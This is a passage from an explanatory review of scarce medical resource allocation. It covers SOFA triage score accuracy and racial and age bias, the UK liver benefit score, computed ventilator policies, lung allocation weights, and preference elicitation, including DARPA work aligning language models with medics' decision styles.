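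A score that predicts well in its developers' own test may not do so at other hospitals. Researchers applied 32 published scores, 23 of them made for COVID-19, to 14,343 patients at 39 hospitals in and around Paris. NEJM Journal Watch reports that none predicted death within 30 days with high accuracy.

These COVID-19 results describe the disease and its treatment from roughly 2020 to 2022, and the 2025 paper by Hermsen and colleagues also uses records from those years. SOFA-2 is a newer version of the score. In 2026, *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* reported an AUC of 0.77 for it among general intensive care patients, of whom 7.2% died. This is not clearly better than the original SOFA, which had AUCs between 0.73 and 0.79 for most ethnic groups in a study of similar patients, *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different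 ethnicities*. More complex machine-learned models may rank patients better, but Hermsen and colleagues knew of none that anyone had used to triage life support, and they doubted that public health agencies would adopt models whose reasoning is hard to interpret.

### Errors by age and race

An overall AUC can hide large errors for particular groups. In the St Louis hospitals, patients under 40 had slightly worse SOFA scores on average than patients over 80. A model that used SOFA alone predicted that 13% of the younger group and 14% of the older group would die, but 5% and 31% did. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* also found that age was the better predictor in patients with COVID-19.

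Many states had removed age from their triage plans under pressure from federal civil rights officials. Hermsen and colleagues, who include Govind Persad, reply that the Age Discrimination Act lets a programme use age as a proxy for something it needs to know but cannot practically measure in each person. They also measure how leaving age out affects the predictions, but whether to permit age as a criterion is still a value judgment.

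The evidence on race is larger but harder to interpret. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, examined 111,885 intensive care stays at 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Black and white patients had the same median SOFA score, and about two thirds of each group fell into the top band of the first Pittsburgh policy. Within that band, 2.7% of Black patients' stays ended in death, compared with 3.8% of white patients' stays, so the score overestimated the risk for Black patients relative to white patients. Comparing only the share of each group in the top band would have missed this disparity.

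Creatinine, the blood marker behind SOFA's kidney points, accounts for part of the error. Black patients have higher average creatinine than white patients whose kidneys work equally well. They also have more chronic kidney disease, which adds points. Among patients with equal kidney points, Black patients had 9% lower odds of death. The platelet points erred by about as much in the opposite direction. The overall gap persisted when the team left out patients on dialysis, and a smaller gap remained after it adjusted for age, chronic illness and diagnosis, so creatinine is probably not the whole explanation.

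To estimate how many Black patients would wrongly lose priority, Miller and colleagues raised the SOFA cutoffs for them by two points, the increase needed for eligible Black and white patients to have the same odds of death. If only the top band received treatment, the change would make Black patients eligible in another 2,601 stays under Pittsburgh's cutoff, or 15.6% of all their stays. The share was 9.0% under New York's cutoff and 6.5% under Maryland's. In a mild shortage under Pittsburgh's bands, the share was only 2.3%, but that was more than half of the Black patients the policy would have turned away.

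The 15.6% may be too high. Matching the average risk of two groups does not show that each Black patient with a score of 6 or 7 was as likely to survive as a white patient with a score of 5. In the band from 9 to 11, Black patients died slightly more often than white patients, although chance could explain that difference. The hospitals' patients were also treated before COVID-19. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* found that in Yale's hospitals in 2020, Black patients with the disease were more likely than white patients to have a SOFA score of 6 or more. In a real surge, Black patients might therefore have lost priority through higher scores as well.

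Replacing SOFA with another standard score would not necessarily help. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found that the APACHE IVa and OASIS scores also predicted too many deaths, especially for Black and Hispanic patients. Their AUCs showed no consistent racial pattern, but a score can rank patients well within each group and still place a Black patient behind a white patient with the same actual risk of death.

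*What Should Be Roles of Federal Clinician Governors in Motivating Equity* (Mikell, Savage Hoggard and Schmidt, 2023) collects proposals for fixing SOFA, including dropping creatinine or replacing it with cystatin C, another marker of kidney function. Adding age improves predictions slightly. Among Black patients in St Louis, SOFA predicted that 13.6% of periods on life support would end in death and SOFA plus age predicted 13.4%, while the actual figure was 12.0%. SOFA-2 had similar calibration across the recorded racial groups. But 14.3% of the patients had no recorded race, and their actual odds of death were nearly twice the predicted odds. An audit by race would miss these patients unless it treated them as a separate group.

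Doctors disagree about whether to use scores with such errors. In a debate reported by CHEST Physician, Chenell Donadee of the University of Pittsburgh argued that some evidence is better than none. Randy Wax of Queen's University in Canada pointed to inaccurate predictions in two pandemics and suggested that hospitals pool their data to build a score for each new disease. Such a score cannot help the first patients, who fall ill before hospitals have data to pool.

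*Protocols for Scarce Resources Draw on Ethical Principles, Empirical Data* (2021) reports a simulation with 998 ventilated COVID-19 patients that gives Donadee some support. A lottery saved the fewest lives, SOFA saved more, and choosing the younger patient saved more than SOFA. But survival under the lottery was equal across racial groups, and how many lives to give up for that equality is a value judgment.

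### Who counts as a survivor

A death rate can vary greatly with the choice of outcome. In the St Louis hospitals, 14% of periods on life support ended in death or hospice care. But the 4,026 patients had 11,166 such periods, and the 1,524 that ended this way amount to about 38% of the patients. A patient who comes off a ventilator for nine hours, goes back on and dies appears in the data once as a survivor and once as a death. Hermsen and colleagues found similar results when they used only the first period, so counting repeated periods does not explain SOFA's poor ranking. But a family who took a predicted risk of 14% as the chance of dying in hospital would be badly misled.

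Counting hospice care as death also groups patients whom no treatment could save with patients who refused a treatment that might have saved them. If one group of patients refuses treatment more often, a model will assign the whole group a higher risk, and a triage rule will then give lower priority to members who want everything done. In Miller and colleagues' data, 9.7% of white patients' stays and 5.6% of Black patients' stays involved some limit on treatment. The team still found the racial gap when it analyzed patients without such limits separately.

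Doctors' expectations can also affect the records. If doctors withdraw a ventilator because they think a patient will die, the patient's death appears to confirm the prediction. A model trained on enough such cases will underestimate patients' chances of survival as the doctors did, and testing it on similar records will not expose the mistake.

### The UK liver score and younger patients

All the models above predict prognosis, which equals benefit only for patients who would certainly die without treatment. To rank patients by benefit, a hospital also needs to predict what would happen without treatment.

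Britain's system for allocating livers uses both predictions. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs it, says in *National Liver Offering Scheme* that it introduced the scheme in 2018 to gain more years of life and reduce deaths on the waiting list. The scheme covers livers from donors whose brains have died, about half of the supply. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that the planners chose to prioritize the patients who would gain the most from a transplant, after also considering treating the sickest first or choosing those who would live longest afterward.

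For each liver, a computer estimates how long each patient would live over the next five years with that liver, and how long they would live without a transplant. The difference is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score, and the liver goes first to the patient with the highest score. Researchers modelled these predictions with records from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit, supplemented with synthetic data. The table gives their median results, so subtracting one survival estimate from the other does not give the exact score shown.

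| | Age 25–49 | Age 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 days | 1,317 days |

The two groups had equally severe liver disease by the standard measures, but the older patients scored almost twice as high. Some older patients reached a score likely to bring a liver offer while they were still too well to meet the minimum criteria for the waiting list. Many younger patients reached such a score only when their disease was severe enough to count as highly urgent.

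The five-year (1,826-day) limit explains much of this. Most patients in both age groups are expected to live for nearly all of that period after a transplant, so predicted survival with a transplant differs little between the groups, and the ranking depends almost entirely on predicted survival without one. The score therefore mostly measures urgency, although its designers intended it to combine urgency with long-term gain.

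A longer horizon could change who goes first, as an invented example shows. A woman of 30 would live 3 years without a transplant and 30 with one, while a man of 65 would live 1 year without and 12 with. Counting only the first five years, she gains 2 years and he gains 4, so he goes first. If the count covered their whole lives, she would go first, because she gains 27 years and he gains 11.

The short horizon can be defended because one patient may die within a year while another has time to wait for a different liver. Planners also lacked longer-term data when the scheme began, as seven patient organisations pointed out in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). The organisations asked for more weight on years gained beyond the fifth, a published, peer-reviewed calculation, and the inclusion of quality of life. Waiting can harm even the patients who survive it. One patient told the organisations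 of waiting more than three years and becoming too ill to work by the second.

Officials had already changed the score before that letter. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records that they updated the score's estimates in October 2022 and, in May 2023, removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient from the models for patients without cancer. The review reports mixed results. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill to stay on the list within a year of joining it. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

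In 2025, the draft of a formal review of the scheme went further and recommended that a revised score not use age as an unadjusted variable, according to *NLOS*, a response from the charity PSC Support. The charity serves people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood. The draft also proposed a simpler score based on need, which might include quality of life. It recommended creating a tool for calculating scores and starting an appeals process immediately. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and that implementation would follow. That may take time, since PSC Support complained that some changes agreed earlier had been pending for more than five years.

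Basing the score on need would change the goal as well as the method. The British Liver Trust notes that doctors can predict who is likely to die without a transplant but struggle to predict how long people will live after one. It considers benefit the hardest of the three goals to measure. Choosing need because it is easier to measure means accepting that it may produce fewer years of life.

### Why benefit is hard to learn from records

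Nobody can observe how the same patient fares both with and without a treatment. A model has to estimate the missing outcome from similar patients who went untreated, and hospital records rarely contain enough of them. None of the 22 hospitals in the study by Hermsen and colleagues ran out of ventilators, so the study's records can show how patients fared on life support but not how many would have lived without it.

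Patients on liver waiting lists can be observed without treatment only until they receive a transplant. If surgeons quickly transplant young patients who deteriorate, the young patients who remain on the list are the more stable ones. A model that does not fully correct for this will overestimate how long young patients can wait and give them too little priority. The Scottish modelling study could not measure the size of this error, but it warned that biased waiting-list data and short follow-up might make the benefit predictions inaccurate.

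A randomised trial would solve the problem, but doctors cannot withhold a ventilator from a dying patient just to improve a model. A lottery in a real shortage would create the same comparison without withholding any available ventilator. If a hospital followed New York's rules and drew lots among patients with the same triage colour, those who received ventilators would differ only by chance from those who did not. Comparing their outcomes would show how much ventilators raise survival in that group, provided staff also recorded what happened to the patients who lost the draw.

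### Which parts data can settle

Hospitals can test a score's ranking and calibration before they rely on it. For ventilated COVID-19 patients, SOFA ranks only slightly better than chance and makes large errors by age, which is reason enough not to use it alone when the goal is to save the most lives. Data can also show whether replacing creatinine in SOFA reduces its racial error, or whether a new model works in another city. How much a patient would benefit from treatment is also a factual question, but answering it takes better evidence than most hospitals have.

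Data cannot determine whether a patient who leaves hospital and dies a month later counts as saved, whether the thirtieth year after a transplant matters as much as the first, or whether the sickest should come before those who would gain most. Any optimized policy that uses a model's predictions depends on how its builders answered these questions, so hospitals need to know the answers before they adopt it. The UK's planners now have enough years of follow-up to make the liver score predict survival further ahead, but they would still have to decide whether the 30-year-old should go ahead of a man who may not live until the next liver becomes available.

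## Turning a goal and predictions into an allocation rule

A hospital that has chosen a goal and can predict its patients' chances still needs a rule for deciding who gets a ventilator. Ranking patients by expected benefit is enough if they all arrive together and need a ventilator for the same number of days. In a surge, patients arrive over weeks and their condition changes. A ventilator given to one patient today may be unavailable for another tomorrow, so the rule must cover both who starts treatment and who continues it.

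### A computed rule for ventilators in the Bronx

Grand-Clément and colleagues computed such a rule from the records of 807 COVID-19 patients who went on ventilators at three Montefiore hospitals in the Bronx between March and May 2020. Of these, 543 died and 264 (32.7%) survived. The hospitals used up to 253 ventilators at once but never ran out, so the team knew how each patient fared on a ventilator and could simulate a shortage.

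The team used a Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions in which the next step depends only on the patient's present state and the action taken. It has four parts:

- **States:** the patient's SOFA score and whether it has risen or fallen since the last review.
- **Decisions:** whether to give the patient a ventilator at the start, and whether to continue after 48 and 120 hours. These are New York's review times.
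- **Transitions:** the chance of moving from one state to another, estimated from the records.
- **Costs:** a number for each final outcome, much higher for death than for survival.

The computer works backwards. For each possible state at 120 hours, it compares the expected loss from continuing with that from withdrawing the ventilator, and keeps the action with the lower expected loss. It then does the same at 48 hours, taking the later decisions as fixed, and finally at the start.

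This produces an unrestricted policy, which can give a different instruction for every state. Such a policy would be hard for doctors to follow and for the public to debate, so the team also computed decision trees, which sort patients with a few yes-or-no questions. Simplifying the finished policy into a tree can lead to poor decisions, because the policy's early decisions assume later ones that the tree no longer makes. The team therefore fitted a tree at each step while working backwards, though this method does not guarantee the best possible tree.

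The tree based on SOFA alone excludes patients with a score of 11 or more at the start, or 10 or more at later reviews. Under New York's rules, patients with lower scores can lose their ventilator if they are not improving.

To compare the rules, the team simulated the spring of 2020 with fewer ventilators, drawing patients at random from the records 100 times. Patients received ventilators in order of arrival until none were left, and then triage began. The main results assume that 99% of excluded patients die, although the clinicians on the project considered 90% or 95% reasonable. With 180 ventilators, the averages were as follows.

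| Rule | Deaths | Deaths beyond the 543 without a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York 2015 | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| SOFA tree | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| Unrestricted policy | 568.5 | 25.5 |

The tree prevents about nine of the 40 deaths that the shortage causes under New York's rules, and the unrestricted policy prevents about 14. A hospital that insists on a readable rule would therefore save five or six fewer people in this simulation, and whether readability is worth those lives is a value judgment. New York's rules save only two or three more people than first come, first served. Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that such a small advantage may not justify taking a ventilator from anyone.

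New York's rules did worst at the first decision. More than 40% of the patients they excluded at that point would have survived on a ventilator, compared with 32.7% if staff had excluded patients at random. This may be partly because the team coded patients with a SOFA score of 0 into New York's green category and so refused them ventilators. But every patient in these records needed a ventilator, and at least a quarter had a score of 0 or 1 when doctors intubated them. A real triage officer would be very unlikely to refuse a patient in respiratory failure because of a good score.

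All the rules performed better at reassessment, when the patients they excluded were less likely to have survived anyway. A patient's condition after two days on a ventilator evidently predicts survival better than the score at the start. This favours giving more patients a trial of ventilation, though it also means withdrawing ventilation from more patients.

Adding age to the tree increased deaths, mainly because the new tree excluded about 234 patients on average instead of 192. The paper's more convincing explanation is that dividing 807 patients by age as well as SOFA leaves too few in each group for reliable estimates. The paper also suggests that age may be a poor predictor of death from COVID-19. This is doubtful because survivors in its own data were 60 on average and those who died were 66, and the larger studies by Hermsen and colleagues and others found age more informative than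 SOFA. A tree that could also use chronic illnesses and body mass index did about as well as SOFA alone.

The comparison gives the computed rules an advantage because the team built and tested them on the same 807 patients, whereas New York had fixed its rules five years before the disease appeared. A fairer test would use patients from another hospital or a later wave.

### The values in the cost function

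The model follows one patient at a time and has no queue for the ventilator, so the team represented waiting patients through the costs. A death costs C = 100 and a survival costs 1. Each further period on the ventilator multiplies the cost by ρ = 1.1. If the patient was excluded, the model divides the cost of death by γ = 1.5 and multiplies the cost of survival by γ.

| Outcome | Before the 48-hour review | Between the reviews | After 120 hours |
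|---|---|---|---|
| Dies on the ventilator | 100 | 110 | 121 |
| Dies after exclusion | 67 | 73 | 81 |
| Survives on the ventilator | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Survives after exclusion | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

A death after exclusion therefore counts a third less than a death on a ventilator. This discount represents the good the ventilator could do for another patient.

A simplified example, which is not one of the paper's results, shows how much the discount can matter. Suppose there is a single decision with no later reviews, 99% of excluded patients die, and γ is 1.5. Excluding a patient has an expected cost of 0.99 × 66.7 + 0.01 × 1.5, or about 66. Ventilating a patient whose risk of death is r has an expected cost of 100r + (1 − r). The two are equal when r is about 66%, so the rule with the lowest expected cost excludes every patient with a higher risk. The cutoff rises to about 82% if γ is 1.2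 and to 99% if γ is 1.

A patient with a 75% risk of dying would therefore get a ventilator at γ = 1.2 but not at 1.5, even though the stated goal and the prediction are the same. At 1.5, this simplified rule would deny a ventilator even to the average Bronx patient, since 67% of the Bronx patients died. The full model is less strict, partly because it allows treatment to be started and then reviewed two days later.

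Grand-Clément and colleagues tested other values and found that the simulated results were stable over a wide range. The SOFA tree did not change when they varied γ from 1 to 5 and ρ from 1 to 4.8, while keeping the cost of any death above that of any survival. Performance became very poor only when ρ was 5 and the costs of death and survival were too close together. This is good evidence that their tree did not depend on the choice of 1.5, but weaker evidence about other models. A tree that can divide patients only at whole SOFA scores may stay the same when the costs change, while a rule based on finely graded risks would shift its cutoff.

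If the goal is to save the most lives, γ should depend on how many lives the ventilator would save if the next patient had it, not on anyone's moral opinion. Analysts can estimate that number from the size of the shortage. If there are ventilators to spare, γ should be 1. The duration penalty ρ counts against patients who recover slowly, which Utah's agreement with federal officials rules out. A hospital could meet the legal objection by setting ρ to 1, but it would then ignore that a long stay keeps others waiting.

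### Lives and life-years in an English simulation

Whether an allocation rule seems worthwhile can depend on the goal. Richard Wood, who led modelling for a regional health service body in south-west England, worked with colleagues to simulate intensive care triage using the records of 9,505 hospital patients. According to a summary by HDR UK, the national institute for health data research, triage at the moment a patient needed a bed had little effect on deaths but reduced the life-years lost by up to 8.4% (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 18.7%).

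The team also tested "reverse triage", in which staff immediately discharge a patient who does not meet the criteria when someone who does meet them arrives. This reduced the loss of life-years by up to 11.7% (2.8% to 25.8%), roughly a quarter of what unlimited beds would have achieved. The best results came from giving priority to patients under 50.

A planner who counts lives would have little reason to adopt these rules, while one who counts life-years would see a moderate gain, though the wide intervals leave its size uncertain. The gain also depends on how the rules are designed, since in the simulation a strategy with too low an age threshold could do worse than no triage.

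### Reserved shares and weighted lotteries

Planners who want to serve several values often add them into one score, as Pittsburgh did when it subtracted a point for essential workers to raise their priority. The effect of such a deduction depends on which patients arrive. If many essential workers with good prognoses arrive, they could take every ventilator, as Minnesota's earlier planners feared. If those who arrive are very sick, the point may help none of them.

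A reserve system instead divides the supply into categories, each with its own ranking of patients. As *Efficient, Fair, and Incentive-Compatible Healthcare Rationing* (2021) describes, each category can then reflect a different ethical principle. A hospital might allocate most ventilators by chance of survival and reserve some for essential workers. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) recounts how the economists Parag Pathak and Utku Ünver took up the problem with a colleague in 2020, after ethicists had called for procedures that could balance several values.

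The size of a reserve does not alone determine its effect. In a small example, four ventilators are available, two of them reserved for essential workers. Eight patients each need a ventilator. They are numbered from the best chance of survival to the worst, and the odd-numbered patients are essential workers.

- **Reserved ventilators first:** patients 1 and 3 take the reserved ventilators. Patients 2 and 4 then have the best prognoses among those left and take the open ones.
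- **Open ventilators first:** patients 1 and 2 take the open ventilators, and the reserved ones go to patients 3 and 5.

In the first case, the same four people get ventilators as without a reserve. In the second, patient 5 gets a ventilator instead of patient 4. Reserving half the ventilators for essential workers can therefore give them a real advantage or none, depending on the order, so planners need to choose the order as carefully as the share.

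Other details of a reserve are matters of optimization. Suppose one ventilator is reserved for nurses and another for residents of poor neighbourhoods. A nurse from a poor neighbourhood qualifies for both, and a second nurse qualifies only for the first. If the system gives the first nurse the nurses' ventilator, the other ventilator may go unused while the second nurse dies. An algorithm that maximizes the number of matches between patients and ventilators avoids this without requiring anyone to give up a value.

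A weighted lottery mixes values differently, by giving every patient a chance but some a better one. This can reduce the number of survivors. Suppose 100 patients like Iris, whose muscular dystrophy lowers her chance of survival to 45%, and 100 like Jack, whose chance is 60%, compete for 100 ventilators, and all who go without die.

| Rule | Chance for a patient like Jack | Chance for a patient like Iris | Expected survivors |
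|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by survival | 100% | 0% | 60 |
| Rank for 70 ventilators, draw lots for 30 | 77% | 23% | 56.5 |
| Chances proportional to survival | 57% | 43% | 53.6 |
| Equal chances | 50% | 50% | 52.5 |

The second row applies Hellman and Nicholson's proposed split between efficiency and equity. It gives patients like Iris slightly less than a one-in-four chance, because the 30 patients like Jack who did not get one of the first 70 ventilators also enter the draw.

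Making patients' chances of selection proportional to survival saves only about one more person than an equal draw, even though it sounds like a compromise. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the chance given to patients like Iris reduces the expected number of lives saved by 1.5.

### How the United States weighted its lung score

The American system for allocating donor lungs combines several values into one score, and its designers recorded how they chose the weights. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which matches donors with patients nationally, used to sort patients into classes. *Changes in Lung Allocation* (Lease, 2021) describes an emergency change in 2017 that put patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital first. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) explains that the list had 36 classes, and that a much sicker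 patient 251 nautical miles away could not rank above one 249 nautical miles away.

Since 9 March 2023, the system has rated each patient from 0 to 1 on several attributes. It multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results, for a maximum of 100 points.

The lung committee first wanted to know what weights the old classes implied. Analysts estimated that distance accounted for 81% of the weight, but this overstates its usual influence. Alcorn (2020) notes in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* that the figure comes from comparing a patient at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, and that distance mattered far less over realistic ranges, though still more than any other factor.

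The committee then asked people what the weights should be. In 2020, 196 volunteers compared the attributes two at a time, on a scale from 1 for equal importance to 9 for extreme importance, taking about eight minutes on average. Transplant hospital staff made up 44% of them and patients 31%, and Alcorn warned the committee not to treat the results as a public opinion survey. Hospital staff gave urgency 56% of the weight when weighing it against survival after a transplant, while members of the general public gave it 36%.

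| Attribute | Implied by old rules | Volunteers, 2020 | Score in 2023 | Score after 2026 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival without a transplant) | 7% | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after a transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Hard to match (blood type, antibodies, height) | 5% (blood type only) | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Under 18 | 4% (for adult donors, favouring adults) | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
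| Has donated an organ | – | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Distance | 81% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

Committees had usually proposed weights, simulated their effects and revised the weights if they disliked the results. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team from MIT and the network's contractor reversed this procedure. Users of the team's dashboard named the outcomes they wanted, and an algorithm searched for weights that would produce them. In one example, a user asked for the fewest deaths, a median transport distance of at most 200 nautical miles and no fall in the transplant rate for young children. The algorithm found weights that met both limits and reduced simulated deaths from 1,077 to 932.

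Some of the team's findings hardly depend on values. In simulation, new rules with the same median distance as the old ones resulted in more than 100 fewer deaths a year. Raising the weight given to children beyond 30% brought them no further benefit in the MIT analysis.

The committee gave distance a weight of 10%. When the weight was below about 10%, lungs travelled farther and hardly any more patients survived, while above 10%, deaths rose quickly. To set the weight for blood type, the team examined 10,000 random combinations of weights. A high weight helped patients with blood type O, who are harder to match, but widened the differences between blood groups, so the committee kept that weight at 5%.

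The committee also extended the measure of survival after a transplant from one year to five, because some volunteers had objected in public comments that one-year survival is a weak indicator of long-term benefit. The change was feasible because the registry's analysts found that five-year predictions were about as reliable as one-year predictions.

The simulations used patients from 2009 to 2011, so the actual results matter more. Respiratory Therapy (2025) reports research showing that patients on the waiting list had a lower risk of dying or being removed from the list under the new score, with the largest improvement among the sickest. The research compared periods before and after the change, so other improvements in care could have contributed.

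The weight for distance later rose from 10% to 15%. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, linked the 2023 score to a rise in out-of-sequence allocation, in which an organ goes to someone ahead of higher-ranked patients. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* says the board responded by raising the weight through emergency action. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms that the board reduced the other weights in proportion. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, says the change took effect in May 2026 without the usual public comment beforehand.

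Five points can reorder patients. Suppose Kira rates 0.7 for urgency and 0.3 for distance, Lou rates 0.4 and 0.9, and they are equal on everything else. With the 2023 weights, Kira gets 20.5 points from these two attributes and Lou gets 19. With the new weights, Lou leads by 22.9 to 21.0, even though Kira is just as sick as before. (The board also changed how the score rates distance, which this example ignores.)

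The board had a reason to accept that tradeoff, because a carefully weighted ranking does little good if staff bypass it, and shorter journeys might make the ranking easier to follow. But OPTN expects the change to reduce out-of-sequence allocation without ending it. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation opposed the change. It argues that the number of lungs given out of sequence had already fallen back to its earlier level when the board voted, and that the lung committee had unanimously recommended leaving the weight unchanged while it monitored the trend (ISHLT, 2026). The society also fears that patients with blood type O and others who are hard to match will lose access.

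In the MIT analysis, deaths rose quickly once distance counted for more than 10%. That threshold came from data on patients listed more than a decade earlier and could have shifted since. The lung committee had asked for more modelling, but ISHLT says the board's change took effect before anyone had completed it.

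## Learning value judgments from people or leaving them to language models

The committee behind the US lung score asked volunteers what the weights should be, then set them itself. Software could take over more of that work by inferring weights from people's choices between imagined patients, which researchers call preference elicitation. Alternatively, a hospital could ask a language model which patient should have priority.

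### From choices between patients to weights

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, applied preference elicitation to kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors. A computer looks for the set of trades that produces the most transplants, and often several sets tie. The team used people's moral views to choose among tied sets, in five steps.

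1. Choose the criteria. A hundred online participants named facts about patients that a policy ought or ought not to consider. Age had 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, health habits 53 and 5, and general health 44 and 9. The team kept these three. Its instructions had given age as an example, which probably raised the count.
2. Invent the patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major illness or skin cancer in remission. This makes eight patients.
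3. Record choices. Another 289 people saw all 28 possible pairs and decided who should get the only kidney.
4. Fit the weights. The Bradley-Terry model, which can also rank players from their match results, gives each patient a weight *p*. It chooses the weights so that the share of people preferring patient *i* to patient *j* is as close as possible to *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).
5. Break ties. The computer finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the sets of trades that reach this number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total weight.

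| Age | Drinking | Other illness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Skin cancer | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Skin cancer | 0.003 |

The first weight is about four times the second, so the model predicts that 81% of people would choose the first patient (1 / 1.236). This ratio does not show that anyone thought saving her was four times as important. The team also never asked participants whether two patients with low weights should come before one with a high weight, which is why it used the weights only to break ties.

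A second version of the model gives each criterion its own factor. Being 70 multiplies a patient's weight by about 0.09, frequent drinking by 0.13 and skin cancer by 0.29. (The published table seems to list the resulting weights beside the wrong patients. The factors here follow the order of the participants' choices.)

Even as tie-breakers, the weights changed patients' chances considerably in simulations of five years of matching. Without them, the computer matched about 62% of every group. With them, it matched the top group nearly twice as often as the bottom one, while the overall share of patients matched stayed the same. Almost all the change affected pairs with hard-to-match blood types, such as those in which the patient has type O. The exact weights hardly mattered, since nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, gave almost identical results.

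Freedman and colleagues do not recommend these weights for a real exchange, which they think should involve patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff.

### What fitted weights miss

A single survey is a good basis for weights only if people would give the same answers again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking groups of 30 and 82 people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The sessions repeated six pairs, with the patients' positions on the screen shuffled. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, people in the larger group gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On pairs that divided opinion, people in the two groups did not give their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time. Careless clicking probably does not explain this, because the larger group could undo each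 choice before confirming it and did so in under 2% of cases.

The instability therefore occurs in the cases where an allocation system most needs guidance, since it doesn't take a survey to show that a patient who is better placed in every respect should go first.

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found much the same. It followed 404 people over three to five sessions, and participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time. The team also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session. A person's models agreed less as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Models trained on a participant's own choices had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable.

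Many participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, and the reason can't be determined from their choices alone. If they had worked out what mattered to them, a system should use their latest answers. If they were tired, the earlier answers are better.

Interviews reveal more about people's reasons. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 people in the United States to explain whom they would give a kidney to. Half used thresholds or similar rules that a fixed weight cannot represent. Some favoured patients with children but gave no extra credit for a second child, whereas a model with one weight per child counts the second as much as the first. Others counted children only if they were young. Four participants changed their minds during the interview about which facts were relevant.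 One said that working hours should not matter, then used them as a sign of quality of life.

The interviews also show that one weight can combine a prediction with a moral judgment. Some participants held drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, others because they thought the patient was partly to blame for the illness. Data can test the first reason but not the second. If a hospital learned that past drinking did not affect transplants, it could not remove only the first reason from a fitted weight.

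Better models can fix some of this. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) builds models from the kinds of rules people describe, including thresholds and diminishing returns, and reports high accuracy. But if a person has no settled view, a more flexible model cannot give them one.

### Copying a chosen medic

The US military's research agency, DARPA, has tried to reproduce the judgment of particular people instead of an average, through its In the Moment programme, for which it chose teams in 2023. DARPA's *In the Moment teams begin work to understand how humans can develop* (2023) describes a first phase on triage in small military units and a second on mass casualties. The programme aims to build software that shares the decision-making attributes of trusted humans, and to score how closely it matches them (Turek, 2024, *DARPA's In the Moment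 (ITM) Program*).

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of the method. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios and labelled the possible answers as high or low on one of six attributes, such as fairness, utilitarianism and "moral desert", the tendency to favour patients who behaved well. To imitate someone high in fairness, the software gives a language model a description of high fairness and samples five answers, then does the same with a description of low fairness. Each answer in the first set counts as a vote for the option it chose, and each answer in the second set counts as a vote against.

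With this method, Llama 2 13B picked the answer matching the target 83% of the time for high targets and 86% for low ones, compared with about 50% without it. Falcon 7B did not clearly improve. Both are small models from 2023. The percentages measure only whether a model can be steered, so a model scores as well for following an instruction to be unfair as for following one to be fair.

*ALIGN* (2025) gives the example of an injured thief and a less badly injured person who had tried to stop him. By default, the software chooses to treat the thief first because his injuries are worse. When set to high moral desert, it chooses to treat the other person first.

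A later study by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, tested whether medics trust software that decides as they would. The team measured how much each of 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, considered a patient's blame for the situation, membership of the medic's own unit, the medic's own safety, and the need to search for more casualties. Participants then rated decision-makers that were close to their own profile, far from it or left at the default.

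Trust was higher for closer matches, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. The effect on delegation was clearer, since delegators preferred the matched software to the default version in 85% of forced choices.

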